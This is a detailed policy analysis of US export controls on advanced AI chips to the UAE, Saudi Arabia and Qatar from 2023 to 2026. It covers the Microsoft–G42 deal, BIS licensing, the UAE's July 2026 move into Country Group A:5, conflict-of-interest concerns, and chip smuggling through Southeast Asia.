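The Biden White House supported the investment because of Huawei's removal from G42's operations, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024). This is the clearest case of a Gulf company giving up a Chinese supplier to get American technology, although the public evidence consists of promises and news reports rather than an inspection.

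After the investment, Microsoft still had to apply to BIS for export licenses for the chips in its own Emirati data centers, and G42 waited another 19 months for approval to buy chips itself.

### The announcements of May 2025

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025, the same week BIS suspended the AI Diffusion Rule. The UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. The campus's first major project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for the American AI developer OpenAI. G42 (2025) names Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners.

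In Saudi Arabia, the main buyer was Humain, a state-backed AI company. Nvidia said it would supply Humain with 18,000 GB300 chips. American chip companies together announced plans to send hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to the two countries.

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had not yet disclosed, and perhaps had not even settled, crucial terms of these plans. The 2023 license requirement remained, so neither G42 nor Humain could import a GB300 without BIS approval. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* nevertheless described the agreements as authorizing chip sales and credited the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule with making this possible.

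The UAE agreement also linked chips to investment. Particle.news' *U.S. Partners with Gulf States on AI Infrastructure, Reversing Export Restrictions*, a news aggregator's summary, mentions a provision under which investment in American infrastructure would match investment in the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE separately pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States.

### The licenses of September and November 2025

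In September 2025, BIS issued Microsoft the first UAE licenses that any company received under Trump. They covered GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft did not explain its conversion, but this would be about 5,000 GB300 graphics processors by TPP, or about 7,500 by 8-bit speed. BIS also approved chips for Oracle's projects in the UAE. According to Hawkins, these approvals did not extend to Emirati companies.

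That changed on November 19, 2025, during Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Because the limit is measured in GB300 equivalents, the companies could buy other chips, such as AMD's.

If each graphics processor counts as one chip, 35,000 GB300s have a combined TPP of 2.1 billion. This is more than two and a half times the three-year allocation that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given Saudi Arabia or the UAE, and five to seven times the amount covered by Microsoft's September licenses.

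The authorization was small compared with the companies' plans. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute, estimated that a gigawatt of capacity needs roughly 500,000 chips. On that estimate, G42's 35,000 chips would fill 7 percent of Stargate UAE and 1.4 percent of the Abu Dhabi campus.

Earlier that day, Humain had announced that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as Commerce approved. During the same visit, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center that his company xAI would develop with Humain (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). That project alone would need about 250,000 chips by Soliman's ratio.

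### What arrived

Approved chips were also slow to arrive. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes slow licensing and reports that only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42, which had hoped for 100,000 a year. Humain received some chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, in December 2025.

| Buyer | Announced | Licensed | Delivered |
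|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion of spending from 2023 to 2029 | 21,500 A100-equivalents under Biden; 60,400 more in September 2025 | The first 21,500 by November 2025; no figure given for the rest |
| G42 | 5-gigawatt campus, including the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents in November 2025 | A "first batch" of unstated size |
| Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents in November 2025 | Some Blackwell chips in December 2025; AMD systems running by August 2026 |

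The AMD systems use the MI355X chip. According to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), the companies announced that the systems were live and serving customers inside and outside Saudi Arabia. The MI355X is well above the 4,800 TPP threshold, so Humain could not have lawfully imported it without permission from BIS.

Soliman warned in January 2026 that an undefined gap between approval and delivery would reduce the chips' value, because each generation leads the market only briefly. He wanted Commerce to set a standard timeline. The conflict with Iran added to the delays in 2026. Leber and colleagues described the damage it caused and expected companies to be slow to build in the region while it continued.

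### What the licenses required

Commerce made the G42 and Humain approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance. It did not publish the requirements, and people familiar with the approvals declined to describe them to Hawkins. They told her that the underlying agreements between governments included terms to prevent technology from being diverted to adversary nations.

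Microsoft wrote that its first licenses required strong cybersecurity and national security measures, and that its September 2025 licenses were based on "updated and stringent" safeguards. Its agreement with G42 suggests what such measures cover. Leber and colleagues add that the US government used export licenses to limit China's remote access to data centers in the UAE, a restriction not yet in the general rules.

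Soliman, who supports the sales, asked Commerce to publish the conditions so that chipmakers and data-center builders would know what to plan for. Publication would also let critics check whether the conditions address the risks they describe. A company's statement that its conditions were strict is weak evidence, since the company benefits if the public believes it.

The investment pledges are even harder to connect to a particular license. Commerce's November 2025 statement listed security and reporting conditions but did not mention investment. The UAE's ambassador in Washington responded to the approval by citing Emirati investments in American data centers, energy systems and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). Investment was therefore part of the political bargain, whether or not BIS wrote it into a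 license.

The data centers also had different operators. Microsoft runs its own in the UAE, and it obtained licenses under President Biden, before BIS approved any chips for G42. G42 is building Stargate UAE for an American customer. The approvals for G42 and Humain went further by letting Gulf-controlled companies own the chips.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar after July 2026

Saudi Arabia and the UAE received identical approvals in November 2025, but the UAE had a longer record with American officials. Microsoft had operated licensed chips there since the Biden administration, and G42 had spent more than a year under its agreement with Microsoft. Saudi Arabia's Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, but it was a new company with no comparable record.

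In July 2026, the UAE entered Country Group A:5, and approved Emirati buyers stopped needing individual licenses. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other Middle Eastern state had the same status. Saudi Arabia stayed in D:4 and outside A:5, so Humain still needs a license for its chips. Leber and colleagues expected the Saudi government to seek similar treatment.

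Humain has continued to expand under the old arrangement. In October 2026 it announced a program with Nvidia to install about 27,000 graphics processors and develop up to 84 megawatts of capacity. The first phase was due to start by the end of the year, and larger deployments were due from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 megawatts were for an unnamed American customer.

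The program might fit within the 2025 approval, depending on which chips Humain uses and how many it has already received. Humain's larger goal of 3 gigawatts by 2030 would not, because it would take about 1.5 million chips by Soliman's estimate. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a Saudi state fund will finance chips, substations and grid connections, and that the state oil company Aramco has bought 49 percent of Humain. Humain can raise money at home, but it can't reach its goal with American chips unless BIS approves many more.

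Qatar obtained the largest publicly announced allowance in the Gulf on November 23, 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set a limit of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.)

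Commerce "has agreed to authorize" these exports, which is a promise about future decisions. It did not specify the chip models or announce any deliveries. The terms require customer checks and security controls on physical and remote access. As with the UAE, the administration presented the deal as part of a wider economic relationship, a May 2025 partnership that it values at $1.2 trillion.

Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) contrasts Qatar's limit with the 35,000 chips approved for each of Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The comparison is fair for Saudi Arabia but out of date for the UAE, where approved buyers no longer depend on the 2025 licenses. Commerce's statements on these deals do not name Bahrain, Kuwait or Oman, which are also in D:4.

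### Keeping the Gulf on American technology

Supporters of the sales argue that Gulf governments will build large AI systems in any case, and that the United States should want those systems to run on American chips. Soliman saw the 2025 approvals as a model that other regions could copy instead of turning to Chinese suppliers. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that the earlier controls gave up influence over Gulf AI to China, and that Chinese systems in the region's cities and security services could be used for surveillance.

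Some evidence supports part of this. ECFR reports that Chinese companies responded to the 2023 controls by offering Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. G42's break with Huawei shows that access to American technology could undo ties with Chinese companies. But Gulf governments preferred American chips even when they couldn't get them, which suggests the Chinese offers were not a full substitute.

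Buying American chips has not made the Gulf states exclusive partners of the United States either. Leber and colleagues note that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, put more money into a Paris data center built around the French AI developer Mistral, and that Aramco has invested in a French quantum-computing company. They read these investments as a sign that Gulf investors want alternatives to both American and Chinese technology.

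### Revenue, energy and leverage

Selling to the Gulf benefits chipmakers. The Commerce Department valued Qatar's 300,000 chips at tens of billions of dollars. The Gulf also offers energy and investors that AI companies now need.

Capital also flows from the United States to the Gulf. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE by the end of 2029, including more than $10 billion on data centers and other capital investments, and stressed that it did not raise this money there. The Emirati and Qatari pledges to the United States are far larger, but they cover many industries and years, and the announced totals do not show how much either country would have invested without the chips.

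Lawfare's article argues instead that Washington can use the deals to align Gulf technology with American goals. Individual licenses suit this purpose because BIS can approve a first batch, inspect how the buyer uses it, and attach new conditions to the next. Chips also age quickly, so a buyer has to keep returning for new ones. G42's slow start might reflect this caution, though ordinary delay would look the same from outside.

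Gulf governments see leverage for themselves too. Semafor reported in February 2026 that they were betting Washington would protect countries on which Google, Microsoft and OpenAI depended, an idea it called untested. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies". If the governments are right, every American data center in the Gulf makes it harder for Washington to withhold the next license.

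### Diversion and Chinese customers

According to Hawkins, some national-security hawks in the Trump administration raised concerns that, given the Gulf states' continuing ties to Beijing, powerful computers or AI systems in the Gulf could benefit China's military. Someone could ship the chips to China, or a Chinese customer could use them over the internet.

Licenses are better suited to preventing physical diversion of chips than remote use by Chinese companies. Inspectors can count tens of thousands of chips when they are in a few large data centers at known addresses. A license can also forbid remote use by Chinese companies, but enforcing this means checking each customer's identity and ownership, and a customer can rent through an intermediary. Microsoft's agreement and the Qatar deal repeatedly mention customer checks, which suggests that officials took this risk seriously. Without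 the license terms or any audit results, outsiders cannot tell how well the checks work.

*Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defense institute RUSI, raises a separate concern that Gulf governments could themselves use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or military purposes. Keeping chips away from China does not address this. Of the measures Microsoft has described, the promise of "responsible AI" comes closest, but it is much less specific than a limit on chips.

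The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University doubted that exporting so much technology with military uses would make the region more stable. But it thought it fair to question whether Biden's defensive approach had worked, and concluded that the risks could be overcome if officials took them seriously and compared them with the alternatives.

### Computing power moving abroad

*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) warned against replacing American dependence on the region's oil with a similar dependence for AI. A data center in Abu Dhabi is subject to Emirati government decisions and regional wars, even if an American company runs it.

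The licenses issued by mid-2026 did not create such a dependence. By Soliman's ratio, the 70,000 GB300-equivalents approved for G42 and Humain together would need about 140 megawatts. The announced plans could create one, since the Abu Dhabi campus alone would hold about 2.5 million chips at full size and Qatar's allowance would add about 600 megawatts. The 2026 war also strengthened the warning by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy.

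Matching investment only partly answers the objection. It would increase capacity in the United States as well as in the Gulf, but American companies that had moved important work to Abu Dhabi would still be exposed if something happened there.

### Business ties with the Trump family

Critics also question whether private interests influenced the decisions. Leber and colleagues write that key figures around Trump have benefited from Emirati connections. They cite an Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial, the cryptocurrency business of the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. The business reportedly sold the stake to investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, shortly before Trump took office in January 2025.

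World Liberty has denied that the investment had anything to do with chip policy. Trump has said that he did not know about the investment and that his sons handle the business.

The reported facts amount to a conflict of interest, because the president's family would have received money from an investor whose company needed decisions from the president's administration. They do not establish that the money changed a decision. Commerce set the same limit for Humain and G42 on the same day in November 2025, and the administration had diplomatic and commercial reasons for both approvals. But this equal treatment does not rule out influence on the administration's broader policy toward the UAE, and it is harder to judge whether G42 met the standard BIS would have applied to another buyer because the license terms are unpublished.

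## The UAE enters Country Group A:5, July 2026

At the start of July 2026, G42 could buy American AI chips only within its November 2025 approval, which covered the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. On July 10, BIS issued a final rule that let the company receive them without a license, in any quantity, until April 6, 2027. The rule also took the UAE off two lists of countries of concern and put it in Country Group A:5, alongside Germany and Japan.

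Although the UAE joined A:5, BIS kept the license requirement on AI chips for the country as a whole and lifted it only for buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. The rule took effect on July 10 without a public comment period, and the Federal Register published it four days later as 91 FR 43034.

### What leaving D:3 and D:4 opened

The UAE was previously in Group B and in groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles). Group B let exporters use several license exceptions, such as the one for shipments of limited value, but the two D listings removed many exceptions for goods related to those weapons. For example, BIS said exporters could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile controls at an Emirati trade show. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), a law firm's commentary, called this a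 "mixed signal" about a close security partner.

Removing the UAE from both groups made more exceptions available. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), another law firm's summary, exporters can now use them for:

- missile-controlled equipment that their own employees take to the UAE as tools of their trade
- certain goods that a company in a Wassenaar country sends on to the UAE
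- controlled goods in unaccompanied baggage
- certain cybersecurity products for Emirati government users

The last of these, the exception for cybersecurity products, attracted little attention. It covers intrusion software and network-surveillance tools, and the EAR bar its use for government users in any D country. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that Emirati government bodies now appear to be eligible, although BIS said only that "additional provisions" of the exception would become available. This change may matter as much as the chips to anyone worried about surveillance by Gulf governments.

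By removing the UAE from D:4, BIS also lifted restrictions on missile-related uses. Previously, exporters needed a license for goods they knew an Emirati buyer would use in rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers, and similar restrictions applied to American engineers and companies that supported such projects.

Goods on the Commerce Control List that needed a license for the UAE still need either a license or an exception. The law firm Morgan Lewis therefore called the change "not a wholesale decontrol" in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The State Department's separate controls on weapons and many space products did not change either, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) notes.

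### Strategic Trade Authorization for named recipients

In other A:5 countries, any buyer that meets the conditions can receive goods under STA. In the UAE, the ultimate consignee (the main party abroad that receives the goods) and every end user must be on the new list as approved specifically for STA. Distributors and other intermediaries do not have to be on it.

Unlike in the Polish aircraft-parts example, an Emirati company that maintains the air force's planes can't receive the parts under STA, because BIS approved the UAE's armed forces but not their contractors. The exporter could send the parts to the armed forces under STA or apply for a license to supply the contractor.

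BIS expected STA to help with oil and gas production, desalination and civil nuclear power. But BIS's approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, and the state oil company ADNOC is not among the companies that BIS named in July. On satellites, Greenberg Traurig noted that BIS had approved no Emirati commercial space company. The benefit to Emirati industry therefore depends on which companies BIS approves later. The UAE government can use STA immediately, including for drones below a set range and payload, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026).

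STA approval may also affect Emirati investment in the United States. Foreign investors generally have to notify CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, before certain deals involving technology they would need a license to receive. Morgan Lewis says an investor eligible to receive the technology under STA may not have to notify the committee. This exception appears to apply only to the Emirati government, since neither of the two Emirati companies on the list has STA approval.

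### How BIS kept the license requirement for chips

Without special provisions, the move to A:5 would have ended the license requirement for AI chips throughout the UAE. The October 2023 requirement applied to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. The UAE had left D:4 and joined A:5, so it no longer met either condition.

BIS used different legal methods for the two classes of chips. For the weaker 3A090.b chips, it rewrote the license requirement to name the UAE in addition to the country groups. It also added that "a license is not required" when the ultimate consignee and all end users have approval.

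BIS did not change the license requirement for the more powerful 3A090.a chips. The worldwide requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations, so BIS announced in the introduction to the UAE rule that it would continue to enforce it for the UAE. In effect, BIS relied on a provision it had promised 14 months earlier not to enforce. Baker McKenzie (2026) also describes an amendment for one class of chips and an explanatory comment for the other.

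The exemption for approved buyers had an equally informal basis. The text of the 3A090.a requirement contained no such exception, but Covington inferred one from the rule's introduction and from Supplement No. 8, which refers to both requirements. Nobody seriously doubted that BIS intended the exemption. The November 2026 rule later removed the worldwide requirement.

In July the UAE was in A:5, yet a private hospital in Dubai needed a license for a single H100. Oddly, a private hospital in Malaysia, which is in neither A:5 nor A:6, needed no license until November.

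### Who is on the approved-entity list

The table shows the list as BIS published it in July 2026, with three groups of buyers outside it for comparison.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a license | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and Armed Forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
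| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS promises favorable review | No | Not applicable |
| State-owned corporations, and contractors and grantees of government agencies | No | No | Not applicable |
| Other private companies | No | No | Not applicable |

Core42 is G42's cloud-computing and AI-infrastructure subsidiary. BIS listed it separately because the entry for G42 does not cover subsidiaries in general, while the entries for the American companies do.

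Every end user must have approval, so a listed buyer cannot extend its license-free access to others. G42 can receive chips for Stargate UAE, the cluster it is building for OpenAI, because both companies are on the list. Transferring some of those servers to an Emirati bank would require a license. The companies' approvals also differ, which matters when they share a site. BIS wrote that STA would let the American companies receive thermal imaging cameras and other security equipment for their data centers, but an exporter could not use STA for the same cameras if G42 were going to use them.

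The list is looser than the 2024 program for approved data centers, which specified each operator's address and the goods it could receive. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42 and set no limit on quantity. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) also noted that G42 had no published limit.

The EAR's restrictions on particular buyers and uses still apply after approval. The headquarters test requires an exporter to get a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi. The EAR also restricts training AI models for Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence. A seller must stop if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

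### April 6, 2027, and the meaning of "U.S. company"

BIS gave G42 and Core42 270 days, until April 6, 2027, to become "U.S. companies." If they do not, they will have to apply to keep their approval, according to the introduction to the rule. The rule does not define the term.

Lawyers and officials have interpreted the phrase differently. Morrison Foerster took it to mean a company headquartered in the United States. The Jerusalem Post, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become a US company owned mainly by American investors. The phrase could also mean a company incorporated in an American state. G42 could meet that test with some paperwork while keeping its current owners and leaving its managers in Abu Dhabi. Selling a majority of its shares would be a much larger change, and even that might not settle where its headquarters are,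 a question the headquarters test has raised since 2023.

Under the binding text, a note to the list in the Federal Register, both approvals expire automatically on April 6, 2027, "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Unlike the introduction, the note does not mention becoming a US company. Read literally, it would let BIS extend G42's approval even if the company had not changed, or let the approval lapse even if G42 had restructured completely. The deadline gives the US government leverage over G42 for nine months, but BIS has not committed to a standard for using it.

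### Joining the list, and the promise to MGX

Other companies in the UAE, including American ones, can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, the EAR's existing procedure for written guidance. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide whether to approve the company for AI chips, STA or both, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS has five more days to notify the company and, if it is approved, to start adding it to the list. The procedure does not mention the Defense and Energy departments, both of which had seats on the committee that reviewed data-center operators under the 2024 program.

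BIS said it would judge each case on national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so. Greenberg Traurig called the process "undefined" because BIS had not explained what a request should contain. The section of the EAR that BIS cited covers advisory opinions in general and has no instructions for these requests.

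No addition to the list has become public since July. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, still showed the July wording for government agencies and G42 as of its last update check on August 26, 2026. A company that applied on the first day should have had its answer by August 14. But the time limits do not cover publication of an approval, and BIS does not have to announce requests or refusals, so companies may have applied even though no new names have appeared.

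MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but BIS states in one sentence of the rule's introduction that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX to export semiconductors and servers to the UAE. MGX's suppliers still have to apply for each license, and officials can attach conditions or refuse. BIS did not explain why it gave this assurance to MGX and to no other unlisted company.

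### BIS's reasons

BIS cited defense ties first. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India then shared. BIS pointed to decades of cooperation against Iran and the groups it supports, and wrote that the UAE had played "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post reports that Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the operation started and cited India as a precedent.

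BIS's economic reasons were trade and investment. It described the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. It did not explain how it calculated that figure or whether the total included the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge. BIS also said in its announcement that the UAE had committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

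These are reasons to reward the UAE, but they do not show that chips are safe there. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran, but that this did not necessarily show it could keep a data center secure.

BIS's remaining reason does concern diversion. The agency called the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and noted that an American export-control officer works there with local authorities. It gave no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions.

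BIS expected the rule to eliminate only about 50 license applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. The estimate is a poor guide to the number of chips involved, because one application can cover thousands. BIS also attributed the saving to the additional license exceptions, so it may not have counted chip applications at all. By BIS's averages, an exporter spends about half an hour on an application and an hour and a half on the paperwork for an exception. Exporters benefit mainly from no longer having to wait for a decision, which could take months.

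### "License-free" in the press and in the regulations

Microsoft had been importing chips into the UAE under license since the Biden administration, and most Emirati companies still needed licenses after the rule, so Il Foglio's headline was wrong to say that Trump had lifted a "ban" on chip exports to the country. Two other reports were more careful. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, wrote that the government and approved companies would have license-free access. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, also linked license-free access to the Emirati government.

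Military goods and satellites move under License Exception STA, which requires signed statements and records. AI chips going to a listed buyer need no exception, because BIS does not enforce any destination-based license requirement on those shipments. The press often reported that the rule removed license requirements, and Squire Patton Boggs objected that it only widened access to license exceptions, which is right for military goods and satellites but wrong for these chips.

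### Trust in named firms instead of regime membership

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Commerce why the UAE was in A:5. In a letter published on August 5, she wrote that every other A:5 country belongs to at least one of the four export-control regimes, while the UAE belongs to none and has not sought to join (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Membership gives the United States some assurance about goods that leave its own territory.

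India's addition to A:5 in 2018 had already weakened the link between the group and the export-control regimes, but India belonged to three of the four. Squire Patton Boggs described the UAE arrangement as replacing trust in a state with vetting of particular organizations. For AI chips, this is a reasonable substitute. None of the regimes controls 3A090 chips as such, so membership would not have obliged the UAE to stop their resale, and a few large buyers are easier to monitor than a whole country.

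This substitute for trusting the state is weaker for military goods, because BIS approved the UAE's government agencies for STA as a class, without listing individual ministries or units. For those agencies, BIS is trusting the state. Warren wrongly suggested that STA requires no end-use documentation. The exporter must still obtain a signed statement from the buyer, which for military goods includes limits on who may use them.

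BIS can also easily reverse its approval of named firms by removing a company, or the whole country, with a notice in the *Federal Register*. This protects the United States if G42 misbehaves, but a company planning a long-lived data center has to consider that a later administration may withdraw the approval.

### Diversion and the lost license conditions

Career staff at the Commerce Department warned of major security risks before the rule, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which cited three former officials who knew of the staff's reports and two other people. Those reports are not public. Warren's letter also described the UAE as a leading transshipment hub for illicit trade with China and the Middle East. She quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that American intelligence had intercepted communications showing that China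 aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology.

Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, wrote in an August 19 letter that Commerce had provided no evidence that the UAE had fully ended its cooperation with China on AI (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They also asked which changes in Emirati conduct had led to Commerce's decision, whether other departments had agreed, and what the two governments had signed.

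Before the rule, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told members of Congress that G42's ties to China had ended "to the best of his knowledge", after "very thorough due diligence", according to a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He also said the Emirati government had taken "verifiable steps". In March 2026, a joint US-UAE working group noted G42's progress on its "Regulated Technology Environment", a system of safeguards for American technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). After the rule, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

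These answers show that American officials examined G42, so the claim that nobody considered the risk is implausible. But the officials did not publish their findings, and Al Kaissi's company benefits from the rule. More importantly, Supplement No. 8 does not require G42 to maintain its safeguards. At the working-group meeting, the State Department had tied continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", but BIS left that condition out of the list.

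Leber and colleagues make the related criticism that BIS gave up the conditions in its earlier licenses, which had limited China's remote access to Emirati data centers. G42 could now buy chips without those licenses. This was probably the rule's most serious weakness in July, because the headquarters test does not cover rented computing power. In November, BIS partly restored the limit by adding a worldwide control on data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

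The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) contrasted G42's new access with a statement by the head of BIS that the agency was short of enforcement staff. Fewer licenses might free some officials for inspections, but inspectors would also have less information about where to look.

### What the United States received, and who benefited

Leber and colleagues found little that the UAE had given in return, with no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The UAE's investment commitments and G42's planned conversion into a US company are partial exceptions. The conversion would give American authorities more oversight of G42, but it was still a plan when BIS granted the access.

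The rule also revived questions about the Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump and Witkoff families' cryptocurrency business. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Warren said that the president had made $263 million in connection with the deal. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks cited reports that his family had received about $187 million. MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

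The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Under Secretary Kessler testified in July that he had not discussed the UAE's export status with World Liberty or the president's family, but he did not answer when Kamlager-Dove asked whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had. No public evidence shows that the money influenced the rule. The UAE's help in the war could justify better treatment for the country, but it does less to account for the unexplained sentence about MGX, which makes a promise to one investment company.

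### War damage and requests from other countries

Permission to buy chips may not quickly lead to data centers that use them. Iranian missiles and drones have hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. When Leber and colleagues wrote, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, slightly less than in the United States. Leber and colleagues calculated that a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending would probably make returns lower than at an American site.

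Leber and colleagues expected Israel and Saudi Arabia to ask for A:5 status too, and Morgan Lewis expected the UAE rule to serve as a template. But Squire Patton Boggs noted that nothing in the rule indicates whether BIS will repeat the arrangement elsewhere. Commerce's November agreement with Qatar did not offer a place in A:5.

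## Diversion, remote access and the November 2026 rule

Most countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, never needed an arrangement like the UAE's because exporters could already send them AI chips without a license. By 2026, American officials suspected that Chinese companies were using large numbers of the chips sent to these three countries. Smugglers were illegally moving some chips on to China. Other chips stayed in Southeast Asian data centers and Chinese companies used them over the internet, which was mostly legal.

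The remote-access rule of November 19, 2026 addressed both problems. It required a license for data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five countries that could previously receive them without one.

### Estimates of smuggling and the court cases

Researchers cannot count smuggled chips directly, so they infer the total from the smuggling that has been discovered. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used this approach to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is almost three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as Poland over three years, but the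 range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor or major source of China's supply.

In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. It used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. Because the figure is a minimum and draws on documents, it is better evidence that the trade was large than any estimate of the annual total is.

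Court cases cover far fewer chips but show how smugglers worked. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending 400 A100s to China, and trying to send newer chips, through Malaysia and Thailand. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers worth $390 million, which had gone on to Malaysia.

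License-free access made this kind of smuggling easier. A smuggler needed a plausible buyer in Malaysia or Thailand, and because the exporter did not need a license, no American official examined that buyer before the chips left. But a license requirement would not have stopped everyone, since people willing to lie to a supplier may also lie to BIS.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centers across Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports an allegation that Megaspeed used its regional subsidiaries to funnel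 more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

The allegations differ in their legal consequences. If Megaspeed sent chips to China without a license, it broke the law. If it was really a Chinese company's subsidiary, its suppliers needed licenses under the headquarters test. If it was a genuine Singaporean company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, it may have done nothing illegal. The photo caption in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the company as suspected of selling remote access, the mildest of these possibilities.

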